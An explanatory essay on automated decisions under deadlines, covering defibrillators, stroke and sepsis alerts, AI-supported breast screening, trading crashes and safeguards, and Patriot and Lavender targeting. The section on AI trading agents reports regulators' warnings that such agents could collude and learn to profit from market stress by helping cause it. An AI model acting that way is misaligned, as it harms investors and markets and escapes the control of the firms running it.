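Doctors face deadlines of different lengths. When a heart stops pumping, someone has to decide on treatment within seconds. A blocked brain artery allows minutes and a spreading infection usually hours, while a routine breast scan can wait days. Machines now take part in all four decisions, but only the simplest of them, the defibrillator, decides without a doctor.

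### Seconds: the defibrillator

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return. Without a shock or chest compressions, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth every minute, so someone who collapses in a railway station can't wait for a doctor. A bystander can instead attach an automated external defibrillator (AED), which analyses the heart's rhythm.

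Two adhesive pads pick up the heart's electrical signal, and the defibrillator's software measures features such as its rate, strength and regularity over several seconds. Fibrillation requires a shock, as does a very fast rhythm that leaves the chambers no time to fill. A normal rhythm doesn't, and neither does a flat line, because there is no chaotic activity to stop. On many models, a bystander presses a button to deliver the shock, which formally puts a human in the loop. But the bystander only makes sure that nobody is touching the patient and usually cannot judge the rhythm.

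*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* covers 3,144 of these decisions in 285 people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The AED recognised 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock. It correctly advised against one for all the normal rhythms, 99.7% of the flat lines and 99.3% of the other rhythms that a shock would not help. The 94.9% may be too high, because the study included only patients for whom the AED advised a shock at the first analysis, which left out anyone whose fibrillation it missed at the start.

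Designers accept more missed shocks than wrong ones. Under the American Heart Association's long-standing goals, a device should detect more than 90% of clear fibrillation but advise against a shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms. A miss is partly recoverable because the AED checks again, typically after two minutes of compressions. If its errors were independent, a device that misses 5.1% of shockable rhythms would miss the same patient twice in a row in 0.26% of cases, but a weak signal that causes one miss may well cause another.

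Chest compressions distort the heart signal, so rescuers traditionally had to stop them while the AED analysed it, which also stopped blood flow. Newer programs work during compressions and request a pause only when they can't reach a decision. One of them, cprINSIGHT, needed no pause in 70% of analyses in a study of 890 cardiac arrests, according to *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (2026). When it reached a decision, it recognised 96% of fibrillation and 98% of normal rhythms. It can be fast in the easy cases because it can request a pause in the others.

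An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of a patient at risk and delivers shocks by itself, without a bystander. Its software mainly checks how fast the heart's main chambers are beating and for how long, then uses the timing and shape of the beats to tell a dangerous rhythm from a harmless racing heart. The patient may be fully awake, and a wrong shock hurts, can leave a lasting fear of the next one, and in rare cases sets off a dangerous rhythm.

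Waiting a little longer prevents many of these errors. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, doctors set some devices to wait longer before treating and others to treat only very fast rhythms. Both settings reduced wrong treatments by about three-quarters, partly because many fast rhythms end on their own. The automatic recovery system in fighter jets likewise interferes less often because it acts late.

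Defibrillation suits a machine because the software only has to choose whether to give a shock, and it needs little more than one signal to do so. Cardiologists can label thousands of recorded heart rhythms and agree on most of them, so a manufacturer can measure the error rate before anyone's life depends on the device. With an AED, a person has also already made the hardest judgement by noticing that the patient is unresponsive and attaching the pads.

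### Minutes: finding the blocked artery

Treating a stroke takes more decisions. In some of the worst strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and a specialist can pull it out through a thin tube, usually inserted at the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts. But first someone has to notice the blockage on a scan, which may be one of many waiting for a radiologist.

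Stroke software analyses each scan as soon as it arrives and, if it detects a blockage, sends an alert to the stroke team's phones. The doctors look at the images and decide what to do. Because the software only moves a patient to the front of the queue, a false alarm takes up a doctor's attention but doesn't by itself lead to an operation.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software from the company Viz.ai at four hospitals in the Houston area. The hospitals switched on its alerts one at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last because it needed more preparation. Stroke teams are always trying to get faster, and this staggered start makes it easier to separate their own progress from the software's effect than a simple before-and-after comparison would.

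Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts shortened the time from arrival to the start of the procedure, which had been a median of 100 minutes, by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The software took less than five minutes on average, including transmission, and the alert often arrived before doctors could open the images on the hospital's own system.

Even an instant reading could not have saved much more, because staff spend most of the 100 minutes examining the patient, agreeing on the treatment, preparing the room and getting the patient there. The app also gave the team a shared chat and let them view the images on their phones, so better communication may explain part of the gain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that staff may have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alerts.

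The effect on patients is unclear. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts were living independently, compared with 32% of the others, but in such a small trial that difference could easily be chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. That drop is statistically significant but too large to be plausibly explained by an 11-minute difference, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it. The trial also included only patients who had the procedure, so it could not show how often the software raised a false alarm or missed a blockage.

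A later study supports the time saving but has a weaker design. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated before one stroke centre installed the same product with 138 treated afterwards, and reported faster treatment in the later group. The data run from 2018 to 2022, so other changes could have contributed, and one author works for Viz.ai.

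Hospitals can save similar amounts of time without AI. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* (2023) used a Dutch registry to compare hospitals with different routines. Sharing scans through the cloud was associated with a saving of 8 minutes. Assessing patients on arrival in the procedure room, rather than in a room without a scanner, was associated with a saving of 13 minutes. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that much of the delay comes from moving patients and information.

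### Hours: sepsis warnings

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat have many other causes. Hospitals therefore use software that estimates each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, updates its estimate every 15 minutes.

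*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the first version against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the warning might have speeded up.

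One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning based on that order comes after the suspicion it is meant to prompt. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

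The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a 2022 study that covered 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours were about 18% less likely to die in hospital, a figure that CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* also gives.

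That study compared prompt responses with slow ones, so it didn't test whether patients do better with the software than without it. A ward too busy to confirm an alert may also be too busy to look after the patient well, and researchers can adjust for how ill patients were but not for everything. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026 as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, a standard that doesn't require a trial showing that the alerts save lives.

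Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems in the study. The table gives its results with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't.

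| Health system | Ranking accuracy | Alerts for each case caught within 12 hours | Median head start over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

False alarms use up some of the head start. Suppose Emory's 22 alerts reach one nurse at once, each takes five minutes to check, and the real case is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. The patient with sepsis then waits an average of 53 minutes out of an 84-minute head start. At Michigan, the same calculation gives an average wait of 85 minutes, but the head start is seven hours.

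Real alerts are more spread out, and some are repeats about the same patient, which a hospital can silence for eight hours. But silencing repeats doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, and a nurse who has checked 21 patients for nothing may not hurry to the next one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports about 24 false alerts for every true one from the same version and describes this as probably unsustainable in routine care.

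The software can also be too slow. It needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour before a result was available. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, while 95 used the new, better one.

Randomised trials have produced mixed results on whether sepsis alerts save lives. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven trials covering 3,409 sepsis patients. Alerts brought antibiotics forward by an average of only five minutes, and the small difference in deaths could have been due to chance. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies, but some of these were not randomised, so a general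 improvement can be mistaken for an effect of the alerts. In *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025), which used records of 718,000 British patients, deaths fell at all three hospital groups that introduced a screening tool. After the researchers allowed for existing trends, the improvement remained at only two of them.

A larger trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), gave a more favourable result. It covered 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals and tested a simple rule that triggers an alert when a patient has two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. But the unadjusted death rates were almost identical, at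 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients kept changing, but the benefit appears only after it. Patients on the wards with alerts also had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can bring on.

The response to an alert may matter more than the quality of the software. In one trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an emergency department also sent an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. At a Thai hospital where patients already received antibiotics within 50 minutes, an AI alert saved four minutes. In a trial of septic shock alerts summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), 39.0% of patients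 in one group and 38.9% in the other received the recommended early treatment.

### Days: breast screening

A routine mammogram does not need to be read within the hour, but screening programmes produce a great many of them. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read each one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while programmes struggle to find enough staff. Radiologists have ample time to judge each mammogram, but there may be too few of them to read them all.

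The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026). A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the software determined only which ones got a second reader.

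*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

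| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial supports giving most mammograms to a single radiologist with AI support, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers became rarer.

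Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early could still help, and the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel sees a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some small cancers would never have harmed the patient, and treating them does harm. Longer follow-up would help show how many of the additional cancers were harmless.

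When the patient can wait, speed mainly saves radiologists' time. Double reading takes about 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, and a 44% reduction leaves about 1,120. Radiologists could spend the time saved on patients with symptoms, whose cases are more urgent. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, said this might shorten waiting times, though MASAI measured workload, not waits.

Hospitals also have to check that they still get the saving after a software update. On Norwegian mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the update would change which women get a second reader. The change would probably be an improvement. But neither version gave the top score to even half of the interval cancers, so a low score is no reason for the remaining radiologist to look less carefully.

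A pathologist who receives tissue during an operation has to examine it while the patient is under anaesthetic. With most other slides, the pathologist has time to order another stain or ask a colleague. Employers may still set a time limit, as they may for doctors who review insurance claims, and researchers have tested how such a limit affects pathologists' use of AI advice.

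## Securities traders: trading pauses and runaway orders

In securities trading, the tightest deadlines come from other traders' computers, whereas in medicine they come from the patient's condition. If the price of a stock-index future falls in Chicago, the first program to react can sell shares in New York to traders who haven't yet lowered the prices they offer to pay. A program that reacts a moment later may get nothing. A firm profits from being faster than its rivals, whatever its absolute speed, so each firm has a reason to keep spending money on speed.

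*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) describes how far this race had gone. Engineers were laying a transatlantic cable to save 5 milliseconds, and a new chip could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds. A person needs about a second to notice a signal and react, long enough for the chip to prepare more than a million trades.

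### Crashes too short to answer

Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern in the upward direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. The two they illustrate each lasted 25 milliseconds.

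The shortest events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000. Events longer than a second followed a power law, a relation between size and frequency that researchers also find in slower price movements. The relation did not hold for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. Johnson and colleagues concluded that machines alone set prices during events shorter than these thresholds, and that people still have some influence during longer ones.

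Their explanation is that programs working at such speeds have to be simple. In their model, programs that look only at the last *m* price movements have 2^(*m*+1) possible strategies. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 programs average more than 60 per strategy and tend to buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of programs. Without this crowding, they grow only with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many programs cause swings ten times as large.

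The data don't identify the traders, however, and Johnson and colleagues themselves invited other explanations. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares events in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, points to human traders' behaviour as another possible cause. This is plausible because one large sell order placed by a person can use up buy orders at many price levels within milliseconds. The speed of a crash therefore doesn't show whether a person or a machine caused it, but either way nobody can step in before it ends.

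### Five seconds in the flash crash

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted minutes. At 2:32 pm, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the official report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

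High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. For the next minute and a half, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund manager's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. As a hypothetical example, if such resales raised the volume from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would raise its own sales from 900 to 3,600 a minute.

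At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The software looks for stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. IFM, a training institute for the futures industry, explains that each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, and that the pause is meant to stop this chain of sales. Afterwards prices steadied and began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

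The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with the recovery, because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group had an interest in saying so, but a committee advising the regulators also thought that the pause had worked. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee added that five seconds might be too short after major news. A pilot can begin a TCAS manoeuvre in five seconds because the computer has already chosen the direction, but a trader can hardly find out in that time why a market is falling. The pause therefore probably helped mainly by letting programs, and traders who were already watching, place new orders.

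It also covered only one contract. Individual shares ran short of buyers from about 2:45, and some sold for a penny. The market-wide halts then in place didn't activate, because the overall fall never reached their threshold.

The high-frequency traders' share of the blame is disputed. *The Flash Crash*, which uses detailed E-mini trading records, finds that they traded on 6 May as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the official account, because trading that is harmless on most days can still speed up a fall if another program counts it as real demand.

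### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In July 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, installed new software on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the signal meant for the new software started an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop when a customer's order had been filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares and had not retested the program. As a result, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

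On 1 August, 212 customer orders caused Knight's router to make more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, fell behind in heavy trading and couldn't block orders.

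Technology staff then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and more orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's staff had plenty of time by the standards of this occupation, but they used it to diagnose the fault. To disconnect the router, they needed to know only that it was trading far more than customers had ordered. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have acted within about a second, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second.

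### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. This created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

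At 8:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18. The trader could override all the "soft" ones without scrolling down, and did so. Reading the whole list at two seconds per warning would have taken 24 minutes. The most useful warning should have given the total value of the basket, but it stated only that the total could not be found. The next window showed that about $196 billion remained after the "hard" blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

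| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The damage was limited partly because the selling program was spreading the orders over the day. After 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

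The trader found the mistake at 9:07, after noticing that a risk screen showed the wrong position. The team responsible for monitoring was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders while it answered clients' questions about the falling market and checked the news for a cause. Another team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

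The FCA said the most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and its 2022 limit of $4 billion would have stopped the whole order. When the pandemic began, Citigroup also raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and it didn't review the threshold again before the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) adds that supervisors had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls from 2018. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

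### Safeguards that act alone and safeguards that buy time

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to US exchanges to check orders before sending them. Their systems must be designed to refuse orders with implausible prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a financial limit. In simplified form, the last check is:

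*current positions + outstanding orders + new order ≤ limit*

These are pre-authorised limits. The rule already applied to Knight, but Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders, and Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block new orders.

Exchanges also limit trading. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. In 2013, US exchanges began replacing this with price bands, which prevent bad trades instead of reacting to them. For most of the day, a large company's share may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, even a faulty program cannot sell the share for $60.

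| Safeguard | Trigger | Acts without a person | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order above a set price, size or total | Yes | The order is blocked until someone corrects it |
| Price band | A trade outside the band | Yes | None by itself |
| Pause in one share | 15 seconds at the edge of the band | Yes | Five minutes |
| Pause in the E-mini, 2010 | Stop-loss orders about to move the price too far | Yes | Five seconds |
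| Market-wide halt | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | Yes | Usually 15 minutes; the rest of the day at 20% |
| Kill switch | A decision by staff, or a preset loss | Only if the firm sets it up that way | Until the firm reconnects |

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, but the firm keeps whatever it has already bought. If Knight had used one after a minute, it would still have held roughly $150 million of unwanted positions, but its staff could have examined the problem without new orders arriving every millisecond.

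The longer halts give people time to check whether news is true and to look for buyers. Rules can create this time because the deadline comes from other traders, who have to stop as well, whereas no regulator can give the crew of a falling aircraft another 15 minutes. An investor who needs cash can't sell during a halt, but share prices don't fall further while nobody can trade.

The usual objection to halts is that they can speed up the selling they are meant to calm, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who planned to sell gradually over the afternoon may sell everything at once if the market is down 6% and a halt at 7% would leave him unable to sell. China's experience in January 2016 fits this. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. On 7 January, the market reached the first limit within about a quarter of an hour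 of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the second within a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rule after it had been in force for four trading days.

Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the episode doesn't prove the magnet effect, but it does suggest that setting two limits so close together is a mistake. In March 2020, US share trading halted four times after 7% falls, and the market didn't reach the next limit, at 13%, on any of those days. The danger also depends on what investors expect to lose by waiting. A five-minute pause in one share gives them less reason to rush than a halt until the next morning.

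### AI agents as traders

Most of these safeguards apply to an order whether a person, a simple program or an AI model placed it. AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions, still do little trading alone. In a survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 80% of firms used agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than 10% expected them to execute trades within a year. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which says only about 100 firms completed the survey.

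Regulators are mainly worried about many agents doing the same thing. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned about traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This resembles the crowding in Johnson's model, although the cause would be shared training rather than simple strategies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In April 2025, it had also said that models might learn to profit from market stress and so help cause it, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*.

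Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

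Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for everything such agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

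Switching off the AI is riskier than halting trading. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that financial firms may depend on AI to function, so shutting it down might cause more disruption. Firms that also use AI to manage risk or make payments would lose those functions during a crisis, whereas a trading halt would leave these systems running.

Trading halts also depend on an exchange that can stop everyone at once. At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Adrian (2026) warned that AI could bring fast automated trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. Air defence operators cannot call a halt, because the attacker sets their deadline.

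## Air defence crews and targeting officers: approval in seconds

A crew defending a base against a missile must act before the missile lands. An officer who approves targets for air strikes often has longer, because his own side decides when to attack, and his deadline often comes from commanders who want more targets. Debates about military AI tend to overlook this difference and treat both jobs as one problem, in which a person must approve a machine's choice of target within seconds.

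### How Patriot divides the work

Patriot is a US-made system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Its computer classifies each object it tracks by flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an electronic identity check called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. Crews have generally used automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft.

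In an example with invented numbers, a ballistic missile appears on the radar 90 km away, travelling at 1.5 km per second, and the battery has to hit it at least 15 km away. The missile takes 50 seconds to get that close. The computer needs 10 seconds to classify it and the interceptor needs 15 to reach it, which leaves the crew 25 seconds to approve the shot. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has about four seconds for each. An aircraft detected at the same distance but flying at 250 metres per second would leave the crew more than four and a half minutes.

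The computer's classification affects how much time the crew think they have to decide. If it misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, they may rush a decision that could have waited.

### The shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew's screen showed one heading straight for them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They got no reply to their IFF (identification friend or foe) query, so they fired in self-defence.

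The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed at once:

- The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery could check an encrypted IFF code but had not loaded a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
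- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US. It depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The inquiry calls this last condition "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. The crew, not the computer, made the decision to launch.

The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had followed the existing rules.

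Firing early makes more sense when most of the threats on the screen are real. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in the war, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missile attacks. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have faced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

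In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). This time Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Making the launchers ready therefore amounted to approval, although the officer apparently did not intend that.

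The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations. The commander who reviewed its findings added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit should warn of every type of IFF failure. The American task force wanted better identification of friendly aircraft and more operator involvement in Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training.

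The operators already had the final decision, so more operator involvement would not by itself have saved the Tornado. They lacked evidence that the computer was wrong, which a working IFF or a link to headquarters could have supplied within the minute.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian news site *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval".

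The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in these roles. They also said the army had authorised the use of Lavender's lists after a sample suggested that about 90% of its identifications were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

In 20 seconds, a person can read about 80 words or listen to a short piece of a recorded call. That may be enough to catch a wrong name or a woman's voice, but not to find out whether a phone has changed hands, whether a man contacts fighters because he is their cousin, or who else lives in his house. More time would help little if the reviewer saw only the program's summary and not the evidence behind it.

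The number of targets doesn't explain why officers spent only 20 seconds on each one. An officer who reviews 50 names a day at that speed finishes in 17 minutes. Twenty officers working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 39 days. The officers instead described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. A strike can have a short deadline, because the target may leave the building, but officers can usually examine days earlier whether he is a fighter.

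The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This responds to the claim about the system's purpose, but the rule doesn't show how long the examinations took.

Later reporting has supported part of the account. In December 2024 the *New York Times* found that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war, letting mid-ranking officers order strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed. But the 20-second figure still rests on the anonymous officers' testimony.

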